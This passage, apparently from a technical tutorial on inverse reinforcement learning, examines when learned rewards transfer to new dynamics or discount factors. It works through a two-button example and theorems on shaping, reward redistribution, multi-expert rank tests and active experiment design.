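The swap causes the larger loss, because an agent that optimises the second reward still presses Left and loses all 11.

With a discount factor of 0.5, state A is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so Left is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. Right is now better, but the agent again presses Left. It loses only 1, but that is the most any policy could lose in that environment.

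### How the shaping term causes both errors

The second reward is the true reward shaped with a potential of 10 at A. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted penalties of 1 for each step in A cancel the bonus of 9 for pressing Left. With a discount factor of 0.5, the penalties total only 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, so the agent keeps 8 of the bonus.

This is the leftover term from the section on shaping, which is the difference between the two discount factors multiplied by the potential. Here it is 0.4 × 10 = 4 when the agent first arrives in A. The agent arrives there again on every later step, so the discounted total is 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8. Adding this to Left's true value of 1 gives the 9 in the table.

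The second reward leads to the correct choice as long as the new discount factor is above 2/3, because Left is the better button there. Other rewards that fit the same behaviour fail after a much smaller change. With a potential of −70 at A, pressing Left gives −63 and each step in A gives 8. At a discount factor of 0.9, Left is still worth −63 + 72 = 9. At 0.89, this drops to 1.7, so the agent switches to Right, although Left's true value is 8.1. Skalse and Abate use a similar example to show that any change in the discount factor, however small, can reverse a choice if the potential is large enough.

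A designer who stored the potential separately can recompute the shaping term for the new discount factor. At 0.5, the term becomes 5 for pressing Left and −5 for each step in A, which gives Left its correct value of 1. But someone who learned the reward from behaviour has only the sum of the original reward and the shaping term, and can't tell which part is shaping. They may not know the demonstrator's discount factor either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies several experts who share a reward but discount it differently. It proves that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, the true reward may not be among those that fit the experts' behaviour.

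Whether the swap does harm depends on how the program stores the shaping term. The original formula, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, depends on the next state, so it gives 9 when the agent arrives in A, whichever button it pressed. The second reward gives 9 when the agent presses Left, regardless of the next state.

| | Shaping stored by next state (Left, Right) | Shaping folded into the action (Left, Right) |
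|---|---|---|
| Original destinations | 9, 2 | 9, 2 |
| Swapped destinations | 0, 11 | 9, 2 |

If the term depends on the next state, then after the swap the 9 applies to Right, which now leads to A, and both buttons have their true values. The two versions differ only on transitions that never happen in the original environment, such as Left leading to B, so data from that environment cannot show which version a learner has.

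Skalse and colleagues explain that folding is always possible when the current state and action determine the next state, because a reward that depends only on state and action can then contain any shaping term. A reward network that receives only the state and action must therefore fold in any shaping it learns, while one that also receives the next state could learn either version. Even the next-state version fails when the discount factor changes, because its shaping terms were calculated with the old one.

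### Moving reward between outcomes

A reward that depends on the next state also permits successor-state redistribution. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, each with a true reward of 1. A learned reward could assign 101 to the first and −99 to the second. The average is still 1, so a demonstrator behaves identically under both rewards.

Now suppose the odds in the new environment are 60 to 40. The true expected reward is still 1, but the learned one is 0.6 × 101 − 0.4 × 99 = 21. If another action reliably gives 10, the agent should take it, but it will choose the gamble instead and get 9 less in expected true reward.

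Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can produce any error of this kind. If we assign an arbitrary number to each state-action pair whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward fits the original behaviour as well as the true reward does and has those numbers as its expected values for those pairs in the new environment.

The proof amounts to solving two equations for each changed action. In the example, let $x$ and $y$ be the rewards for the two outcomes and $L$ the chosen number:

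$$0.5x + 0.5y = 1, \qquad 0.6x + 0.4y = L.$$

The solution is $x = 5L-4$ and $y = 6-5L$. Choosing $L=21$ gives $x=101$ and $y=-99$, and $L=-1000$ gives $x=-5{,}004$ and $y=5{,}006$. A solution always exists because two different lists of probabilities that each sum to 1 can't be multiples of each other.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a grid whose floor is slippery during learning and dry afterwards. On the slippery floor, an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each with probability 1/3. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Each reward gives the corresponding leftward moves the same values with opposite signs, and gives 0 for moves straight up or down. The two rewards are equivalent on the slippery floor. On the dry floor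 every move is straight, so the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

### Why behaviour can't guarantee transfer

Skalse and Abate prove a general result using the STARC distance between rewards, which is at most 1. If the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, rewards that fit the data can be as far apart in the new environment as the distance allows, so the learned reward could be almost the exact opposite of the true one. This holds even with unlimited data, whether the demonstrator is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal.

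They prove the same for any change of discount factor, provided the dynamics are non-trivial, meaning that in at least one state the agent's action affects where it goes next. If actions never affected where the agent went, it would never have to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, and the discount factor wouldn't matter.

Changing the dynamics in just one state can cause a large error because the theorems place no limit on the size of the rewards. A redistribution in that state can outweigh every other reward in the environment.

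These theorems cover any data that depend only on action-values, but preference comparisons can reveal more. If Bradley–Terry judges compare whole runs, their choices rule out redistribution, so the learned reward can differ from the true one only by shaping. A reward learned separately for each next state then still ranks policies as the true reward does when transition probabilities change, as long as no new transitions become possible and the discount factor stays the same. Whole-run comparisons don't prevent the two failures in the first table, because the swap creates transitions that no judge has seen, and comparisons at a discount factor of 0.9 can't distinguish the true reward from the second one.

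### Bounds when rewards have limited size

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) reach a more hopeful result in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert maximises return plus an entropy bonus, or a similar bonus that makes it take every action sometimes. They also assume that every policy visits every state at some minimum rate, and that rewards are bounded and depend only on the state and action.

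They measure how far apart two rewards are, in Euclidean length, after removing as much of the difference as shaping can explain:

$$d_\tau(r,\hat r) = \min_{\Phi} \Big\lVert r - \hat r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau}[\Phi(S')] - \Phi \Big\rVert.$$

The dynamics $\tau$ appear in the formula because they determine which reward changes count as shaping. In the two-button example, the distance between the true reward and the second reward is 0 before the swap and about 1.4 after it.

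Now take the best policy for $\hat r$ and calculate its regret under $r$, including the bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this regret per step, which means multiplying the usual regret by $1-\gamma$. They prove that it lies between two multiples of the squared distance:

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\, d_\tau(r,\hat r)^2 \;\le\; \text{regret per step} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\eta}\, d_\tau(r,\hat r)^2.$$

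The positive constants $\sigma$ and $\eta$ depend on the environment, the bonus and, for $\sigma$, the permitted size of the rewards.

The square appears because small errors in the learned reward cause a soft-optimal agent very little regret. Suppose two buttons are equally good, $\alpha = 1$, and the learned reward makes one seem better by 0.2. The agent presses that button about 55% of the time, and its regret is about 0.005. If the error doubles to 0.4, the regret roughly quadruples to 0.02.

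The first inequality implies that if the expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward in the original environment, then the learned reward must be close to the true one, apart from shaping. The second implies that if the two rewards are close in the new environment, the regret there is small. But closeness in the original environment may not carry over to the new one, because a reward change that counts as shaping under the old dynamics may not count as shaping under the new ones.

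### Measuring how much the dynamics have changed

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour connect the two steps with principal angles, which extend the idea of the angle between two lines or planes to spaces with more dimensions. For each set of dynamics, the reward changes that count as shaping form a flat space through zero. To find the principal angles between two such spaces:

1. Choose one direction in each space so that the angle between the two directions is as small as possible. This is the first principal angle.
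2. Repeat this using only directions at right angles to those already chosen in the same space. This gives the second angle.
3. Continue until no directions are left.

The first angle is always 0, because adding a constant to every reward counts as shaping under any dynamics. The largest angle, $\theta_{\max}$, shows how badly the two spaces can disagree. If it is 0, exactly the same changes count as shaping in both environments. If the dynamics are close, $\theta_{\max}$ is small:

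$$\sin\theta_{\max}(\tau_1,\tau_2) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{|A|}}\;\lVert \tau_1-\tau_2\rVert.$$

There are $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, and $\lVert \tau_1-\tau_2\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $\tau_1-\tau_2$, the matrix of differences in transition probabilities, can stretch a vector.

We can find the angles for the two-button example by hand. Let $\Delta_L$, $\Delta_R$, $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be changes to the four rewards. They count as shaping if they leave the difference between the two buttons unchanged:

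| Environment | Condition | Largest angle to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $(\Delta_L-\Delta_R) + 9(\Delta_A-\Delta_B) = 0$ | 0° |
| Left jams 10% of the time and leads to B | $(\Delta_L-\Delta_R) + 8.1(\Delta_A-\Delta_B) = 0$ | 0.7° |
| Swapped destinations | $(\Delta_L-\Delta_R) - 9(\Delta_A-\Delta_B) = 0$ | 12.7° |

The swap reverses which button is better, but the angle is only about 13°. A small angle means that nearly the same reward changes are undetectable in both environments, even if their best policies differ. In both the original and the swapped environment, even a small change in the reward difference between A and B is detectable, because the agent stays in one of them forever. A change that offsets the reward for pressing a button against the rewards that follow can be detectable in one environment but not the other, and the second reward differs from the true one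 by such a change.

The same calculation works for a new discount factor, although the paper considers only changes in dynamics. Changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 gives an angle of about 39°.

### What one expert's reward guarantees

Suppose one expert, observed under dynamics $\tau_1$, has a regret per step of at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that under any other dynamics $\tau_2$, the best policy for the learned reward satisfies

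$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}(\tau_1,\tau_2)\right\},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two permitted rewards. The first term comes from imperfect data, and more demonstrations can reduce it. The second comes from the ambiguity that remains when the data are perfect. Only a smaller change in dynamics or a tighter limit on the rewards can reduce that one. (Demonstrations under a second set of dynamics can give a guarantee for all dynamics, which the next section covers.)

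The two-button example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because an agent that always presses Right never visits A. But a cruder bound in the paper's appendix works with or without an entropy bonus. It says that the regret per step is at most twice the distance between the rewards in the new environment. If the learned reward fits a soft-optimal expert perfectly, that distance is at most $D\sin\theta_{\max}$, so the ordinary regret is at most

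$$\frac{2D\sin\theta_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose we know that all four rewards lie between 0 and 9. Two reward functions in this range can be at most 18 apart. If Left starts to jam 10% of the time, the regret is at most 2 × 18 × 0.0122 / 0.1, or about 4.4. Left is now worth 8.1 and Right is worth 2, so always pressing Right would have a regret of 6.1, which exceeds the bound. Every reward function in this range that fits the expert must therefore still favour Left. For the swap, the same formula gives a bound of 79, which doesn't help because no policy can have a regret above 11.

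The second reward does much better than the bound requires. It gives 9 for pressing Left whether or not the button jams, so its error grows gradually with the jam rate. An agent optimising it makes the right choice until Left jams about 78% of the time, the point at which the true value of Left drops below 2.

### Why the two sets of results don't conflict

Skalse and Abate prove that any change of dynamics allows the largest possible error, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that small changes cause small errors. These results are compatible mainly because the error depends on the size of the rewards. In the redistribution example, changing the odds from 50–50 to 60–40 raised the expected reward by 20 because the two outcomes differed by 200. If the odds change by 0.1 percentage points, the same error requires rewards of 10,001 and −9,999. If every reward lies between −10 and 10,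 that change can shift an action's expected reward by at most 0.02.

The two papers also allow different kinds of reward. If the reward can't depend on the next state, redistribution is impossible. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about arbitrary expected rewards requires this dependence on the next state. Transfer isn't exact without it either, because shaping is still possible, and both failures in the first table involve rewards that depend only on state and action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 that, without a narrower class of rewards, one expert's reward can't transfer exactly to all nearby dynamics. Their later bound avoids this limit by allowing a small error.

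Finally, the STARC distance doesn't reflect how much return an agent could lose. If Left jams 79% of the time, it is worth 1.89 and Right is worth 2, but an agent that optimises the second reward still presses Left. The two rewards rank the buttons in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, the maximum, yet the agent loses only 0.11. Whether this error matters depends on whether someone needs the correct ranking or only a small absolute loss.

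For a practical decision, the absolute loss usually matters more, which favours the bounds. But they apply only if the true reward lies within the assumed limits. Limiting the learned reward alone isn't enough, because $D$ has to cover the distance between the learned reward and the true one.

### How large the constants are

The theorem for one expert is too weak to use as a numerical guarantee, even in tiny environments. Take three states with two actions each, rewards between −2 and 2, a discount factor of 0.9, an entropy weight of 1 and a starting state chosen uniformly at random. With the paper's explicit constants, the bound becomes roughly

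$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; \max\left\{2\times 10^{28}\,\hat\varepsilon,\;\; 580{,}000\,\sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\}.$$

Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 per step would require the expert to be within about $5\times10^{-30}$ of optimal under the learned reward and the largest angle to be below 0.024°. The earlier inequality for $\sin\theta_{\max}$ guarantees an angle that small only if the probability of a single outcome changes by no more than about 0.003 percentage points.

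The factor of $10^{28}$ arises because a soft-optimal expert takes bad actions exponentially rarely, so a tiny error in the observed policy can correspond to a large error in the reward. The exponent is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the problem gets worse as the discount factor approaches 1. It also gets worse as the entropy weight falls and the expert becomes more consistent.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider the Tsallis entropy, another bonus for randomness, which makes bad actions less rare. In the same small environment, it reduces the factor from about $10^{28}$ to about $10^{14}$. They stress that their conditions are sufficient in the worst case and leave open how far the constants can be improved. In the jammed-button example, the cruder bound was enough to determine which button the agent would press. If the data determine the expert's policy almost perfectly, the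 cruder bound is the better of the two unless the change in dynamics is very small.

### Guarantees for an optimal expert

Without an entropy bonus, the upper bound on regret still holds, but the lower bound does not. An optimal expert is also optimal under the zero reward, so a good fit no longer implies that the learned reward is close to the true one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore expect similar guarantees to be hard to obtain in this setting without further assumptions.

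Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, do prove transfer guarantees for an optimal expert, provided the new environment is similar enough to the old one. Their method is pessimistic, which means that it lowers its reward estimates where data are scarce. A short argument shows why this helps. Suppose the learned reward $\hat r$ is never higher than the true reward $r$ for any state and action, and the best policy $\pi^*$ earns at most $\epsilon$ less under $\hat r$ than under $r$. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$, then

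$$J_r(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\hat r}(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J_r(\pi^*) - \epsilon,$$

so $\hat\pi$ has a regret of at most $\epsilon$.

For example, suppose the learned reward matches the true one except that it gives 0.9 for each step in A. It never exceeds the true reward, and it makes Left worth 8.1 in the original environment. After the swap, Right is worth 10.1 and Left is worth 0 under the learned reward, so the agent correctly presses Right. In the original environment with a discount factor of 0.5, Left is worth 0.9 and Right is worth 2, so the agent again correctly presses Right. The second reward breaks the condition because it gives 9 for pressing Left, where the true reward is 0.

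Zhao and colleagues mainly prove bounds on estimation error. Like Metelli and colleagues, they describe each feasible reward by a value for every state and a penalty for every action the expert avoids. Their error measure compares the learned reward with the exact reward that has the same values and penalties. This comparison doesn't identify the expert's own values and penalties, so it can't help a learner choose between the true reward and the second reward.

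### Hand-designed rewards under new conditions

Hand-written rewards can also depend on the conditions in which people tested them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

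They trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the actual goal. The rankings for different discount factors were almost unrelated. Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12 for the three pairs. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of their 400,000 training steps not hungry, compared with about 5,000 to 20,000 for a discount factor of 0.99.

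This doesn't prove that the new discount factor changed the best policy, because the score covers all of training and so also reflects how quickly the agents learned. When Booth and colleagues kept the discount factor fixed and changed only the learning rate, which can't affect the best policy, the correlation was just 0.11. Much of the disagreement between discount factors may therefore come from learning speed. The disagreement still matters to anyone who reuses a reward with new training settings, but a reward with the right optimal policy could fail in the same way.

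Their study of 30 people with reinforcement learning experience gives clearer evidence about changes in layout. Each participant designed a reward function for the grid, and the researchers then computed the best policy for it directly, so learning speed did not affect the results. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions led to the intended behaviour, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

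One participant assigned a reward of 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 when it was both. The agent can then earn 0.5 per step by standing at the water and never eating. In the closest layout, the food is 3 steps away, and the agent has a 73% chance of reaching it without becoming thirsty. In the farthest layout, the food is 9 steps away and the chance is 39%, so staying at the water becomes the best policy.

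Reward code written by language models carries the same risk. Wang and colleagues note that their generated rewards lack the discount correction of potential shaping, so they aren't guaranteed to leave optimal policies unchanged even at the original discount factor. The forward-step bonus that made an agent walk in circles can total 2 with a discount factor of 0.99 but only 0.2 with 0.9. The discount factor, which engineers often treat as a training setting, can therefore determine whether circling yields more reward than reaching the goal.

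## Collecting data that removes the ambiguity that matters

Observing one expert in one environment can't show which of many shaped rewards is the true one, however long the recording. Someone who can still collect data can narrow the choice by watching the expert in another environment, assuming that the reward has a simple form, or adding a different kind of data, such as comparisons. The data only have to remove the ambiguity that would change the agent's behaviour in the environment where it will work.

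### Watching the expert in a second environment

Suppose a soft-optimal expert with $\alpha = 1$ works in the original two-button environment and then in the one with swapped destinations. Let $x = r_L - r_R$ be the difference between the rewards for pressing Left and Right, and let $y = r_A - r_B$ be the difference between a step in A and a step in B. The log-odds of Left against Right then give two equations:

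$$x + 9y = 7, \qquad x - 9y = -11.$$

The solution is $x = -2$ and $y = 1$, so pressing Right gives 2 more than pressing Left, and a step in A gives 1 more than a step in B. The second reward has $x = 7$ and $y = 0$. It predicts a gap of 7 in both environments, so the second expert rules it out.

Cao and colleagues give a general condition for this to work. Two environments are value-distinguishing if the equation

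$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

holds only when at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. Each side is a shaping change in one of the two environments. The condition therefore says that the only change that counts as shaping in both is adding the same constant to every reward. If it holds, two soft-optimal experts with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant.

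It is hard to check this condition directly, because it covers every possible pair of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation:

1. For each environment $i$, write the transition probabilities of every action $a$ as a matrix $T^i_a$.
2. Stack the matrices $I - \gamma_i T^i_a$ for all actions on top of each other to form $M_i$.
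3. Put $M_1$ and $M_2$ side by side and compute the rank, which is the number of linearly independent columns.
4. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2|S| - 1$.

The test follows from the log-policy formula, which gives the reward in terms of an expert's policy and an unknown value for each state. Setting the two experts' formulas equal eliminates the reward and leaves linear equations in the $2|S|$ unknown values. These equations always leave one degree of freedom, a constant added to the reward.

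Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. In the two-button example, the original and swapped destinations give a rank of 4, one short of the 5 needed for three states. This leaves a bonus for being at Start undetermined, in addition to a constant. Adding 5 to the reward for both buttons changes neither $x$ nor $y$, so neither expert would behave differently.

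Each expert reveals one number, and the four rewards contain three unknowns even after we set the constant aside. The observer therefore needs at least three experts, and a better second environment wouldn't help here.

The leftover bonus can do serious harm in a new environment. Suppose Left now keeps the agent at Start and Right leads to A. Under the true reward, pressing Right at once is worth 2 + 9 = 11 and staying at Start forever is worth 0. With a learned bonus of 5, staying is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 and leaving is worth 7 + 9 = 16, so the agent stays forever and loses 11 of true value. Any bonus above about 1.2 has the same effect.

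### Testing for one particular target

If both buttons always take the agent away from Start, the bonus does no harm, because the agent collects it once whatever it does. So it can be enough to know that the reward will transfer to the environments where someone plans to use it. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two experts gives the right soft-optimal policy in a third environment exactly when

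$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} M_1 & M_2\end{pmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} M_1 & M_2 & 0\\ M_1 & 0 & M_3\end{pmatrix} - |S|.$$

Watching a third expert in the target environment would teach the observer nothing new about the reward. For the original and swapped buttons, the left side is 4.

| Target environment | Right side | Does every compatible reward transfer? |
|---|---|---|
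| Left jams 10% of the time and leads to B | 7 − 3 = 4 | Yes |
| Original destinations, discount factor of 0.5 | 7 − 3 = 4 | Yes |
| Left stays at Start, Right leads to A | 8 − 3 = 5 | No |

This weaker test matters because many realistic environments can never pass the stronger one. An agent can't influence the weather, for example, so a bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to every policy's return. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable that evolves entirely on its own, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. In a grid where the wind direction was part of the state, four experts facing different wind distributions left the reward undetermined but were enough to train an optimal agent for other wind distributions.

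The same happened in a standard economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states, the required rank was 799, but the actual rank was only 552. The learned reward still passed the test for a third market with much larger productivity shocks.

### Changing the discount factor, and experts who don't adapt

The second environment can have the same dynamics and a different discount factor. If the expert discounts by 0.5, the original buttons give $x + y = -1$. Together with $x + 9y = 7$, this again gives $x = -2$ and $y = 1$. Rolland and colleagues simplify the test for two discount factors. They subtract every other action's transition matrix from the first action's, stack the differences, and check whether the rank is $|S| - 1$. In the two-button example the rank is 1 instead of 2, and the bonus at Start again remains undetermined.

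Changing the discount factor is much easier to learn from than the swap. After the swap, an expert with $\alpha = 1$ presses Left about once in 60,000 tries, so measuring the gap of 11 takes a very large number of observations. At a discount factor of 0.5, the expert presses Left 27% of the time. An experimenter can't set a person's discount factor directly, but can lower the effective discount factor by ending each run at random. With a 4/9 chance of stopping after every step, an expert who discounts by 0.9 should plan as if the discount factor were 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

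This assumes that the expert has the same reward in both environments and has adapted to the new one. Suppose the expert hasn't noticed the swap and keeps pressing Left 99.9% of the time. The observer then gets $x + 9y = 7$ and $x - 9y = 7$, and concludes that $x = 7$ and $y = 0$. These are the differences in the second reward, so the extra data makes the observer confident of the wrong answer.

### Why passing the rank test is not enough with finite data

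Small errors in the estimated dynamics can make a matrix that fails the rank test appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues show that the test is reliable if each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one in spectral norm and the second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$. With four actions, discount factors of 0.9 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that threshold is about 0.025.

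The expert's policy also has to be estimated, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example of how this can go badly. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward per step is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and $\alpha = 1$.

- In the first expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75% whatever the expert does. The expert's choices have no consequences, so it picks at random.
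- In the second expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount $\beta$.

The pair passes the rank test for any positive $\beta$, but the true reward with its sign reversed fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. With $\beta = 0.01$, the second expert takes the special action in state 0 about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. An observer needs to see roughly 50,000 choices in that state before the difference reaches two standard errors.

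Now suppose the agent acts in an environment where one action in state 0 keeps it there and the other moves it permanently to state 1. An agent trained on the reversed reward stays in state 0 with probability about 96% at each step. Its regret, including the entropy bonus, is about 4.81 averaged over the two starting states, and all of the loss comes from starts in state 0.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank with the principal angles between the two environments' sets of shaping changes. The smallest angle is always 0, so they use the second-smallest, $\theta_2$. If each expert's regret per step under the learned reward is at most $\hat\varepsilon$, then under any new dynamics the best policy for that reward satisfies

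$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

with the same constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ as in their bound for one expert. Each expert confines the reward to a thin band around the true reward and its shaped versions. The learned reward must lie where the two bands overlap, and when the bands cross at a shallow angle, the overlap stretches a long way. In the example, $\theta_2$ shrinks in proportion to $\beta$, so making $\beta$ ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times weaker.

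The rank test passes exactly when $\theta_2 > 0$. For the original and swapped buttons, the three angles are 0°, 0° and 12.7°, so the bound gives no guarantee.

As in the single-expert case, the constants are too large for the bound to be useful as a numerical guarantee. In the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the paper's explicit formula multiplies $\hat\varepsilon$ by more than $10^{18}$ even if the angle is 90°. The bound is more useful for comparing pairs of environments.

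An experiment on a windy grid supports that use. One expert faced north wind and the other east wind, and with probability $\beta$ the wind pushed the agent one extra step. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 and the number of demonstrations per expert from 1,000 to a million. They then tested the learned rewards under south wind and in a windless grid with the actions' directions swapped. Stronger wind made the experts' environments differ more, and the rewards transferred better to both tests.

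### Assuming that the reward has a simple form

If a second environment isn't available, the observer can assume more about the reward. A common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which leaves only the weights to find. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues used three features: sales, remaining capital and new investment. Observing two experts was then enough to determine the reward exactly, with not even a constant left unknown, whereas without the features it was far from enough.

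A stronger restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) built a widely used method on it. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from those of an agent in training, while the agent learns to fool it. The discriminator scores a step with

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

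The term $g$ is meant to capture the reward, and $h$ absorbs any shaping. Only $g$ is transferred to the new environment. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ recovers the reward and $h$ recovers the value function. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises this guarantee and extends the design to agents that combine several skills.

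The 2017 paper also requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If two state-only rewards explain the same expert, their difference must be a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ that doesn't depend on $s'$. So $\Phi$ has the same value at every state that can follow $s$, and since all states are linked, it has the same value at all of them. In the two-button example, Start links A to B, but nothing leads to Start, so the reward at Start stays undetermined.

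The argument fails when the dynamics are random, because only the average of $\Phi$ over the next states has to match. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives environments where all states are linked and the method still can't find a transferable reward. It instead proposes the condition that $P - I$ has rank $|S| - 1$, where $P$ is the transition matrix. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same condition for discount factors close to 1.

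The first expert's environment in the two-state example shows that this condition isn't sufficient either. All its states are linked and $P - I$ has the required rank of 1, yet the reversed reward, which also depends only on the state, fits that expert perfectly. The condition can hold even when every action has the same effect. The test for two discount factors rules out that case because it compares the transition matrices of different actions. Rolland and colleagues note that passing this test is also the condition for one soft-optimal expert to determine a state-only reward up to a constant. In the two-state environment the matrices are identical, so their difference has rank 0 and the environment correctly fails the test.

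The restriction can also be false even when the fit is good. In the two-button example, pressing Right gives 2 for the press itself, which a state-only reward can't represent. But a state-only reward of 7/9 for each step in A and 0 elsewhere still makes Left better by exactly 7.

| | True reward (Left, Right) | State-only reward (Left, Right) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 9, 2 | 7, 0 | 0 |
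| Swapped destinations | 0, 11 | 0, 7 | 0 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 1, 2 | 0.78, 0 | 1 |

The state-only reward handles the swap correctly, unlike the second reward. But at a discount factor of 0.5 it leads to the wrong button, because it places value on A that belongs to the press.

A little data from a second environment can show that the restriction is false. Under the state-only reward, a soft-optimal expert with $\alpha = 1$ would press Left about nine times in 10,000 after the swap. The real expert would probably not press it at all. Those 10,000 presses are enough to reject a gap of 7, though measuring the true gap of 11 would take far more.

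### Choosing which environments to show the expert

When the experimenter can build environments, the choice of environment affects how quickly the ambiguity shrinks. Amin and Singh, who separated representational from experimental unidentifiability, prove that a free choice of dynamics can remove the experimental kind entirely. They assume that rewards are attached to states and that the expert is exactly optimal. Their procedure has three stages:

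1. Pair up the states and let the expert choose, within each pair, where to stay forever. Keep the winners and repeat until one state is left, which is the best.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For every other state, let the expert choose between staying there forever and a gamble between the best and the worst state. Adjust the odds after each answer until the expert is close to indifferent.

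The indifference point places each state on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, much as gambles fix utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 10 + 10 + 7 = 27 environments are enough. Cao and colleagues point out that two environments are usually enough when the expert is soft-optimal, and that such an expert also reveals the unit of reward.

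Amin and Singh give a greedy rule for an experimenter who must choose environments from a fixed list. At each step, the experimenter picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of remaining rewards, whatever the expert does. If the best possible strategy needs $n$ experiments, the greedy rule gets within $\epsilon$ of that strategy's result in about $n\ln(V/\epsilon)$ experiments, where $V$ bounds the initial volume.

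One experiment used mazes with 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and method got some square's reward wrong by more than 5 on average. Moving walls helps because a reward is worth less to the expert when it is farther away. If the expert gives up a valuable square once it is 11 steps away and settles for a lesser one 4 steps away, that choice shows how the two rewards compare.

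Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bring active choice to soft-optimal experts and finite data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that its size is limited and that the learner knows $\alpha$. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeats three steps:

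1. Estimate the reward from all demonstrations so far.
2. For each available environment, calculate how much a demonstration there would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still poorly known.
3. Ask for the next demonstration in the environment that would reveal the most.

A demonstration is most informative when the expert's choice is uncertain and the available options lead to very different futures. In the original two-button environment, 1,000 presses give only a very rough estimate of the gap. But if Left jams 78% of the time, the buttons are almost equally good, and the same number of presses gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.06.

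Villin and colleagues prove that after $n$ rounds, the worst regret over the available environments falls as $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward those environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. For other environments, a second error term remains, from the parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. If only the original and swapped buttons are available, no number of demonstrations will determine the bonus at Start.

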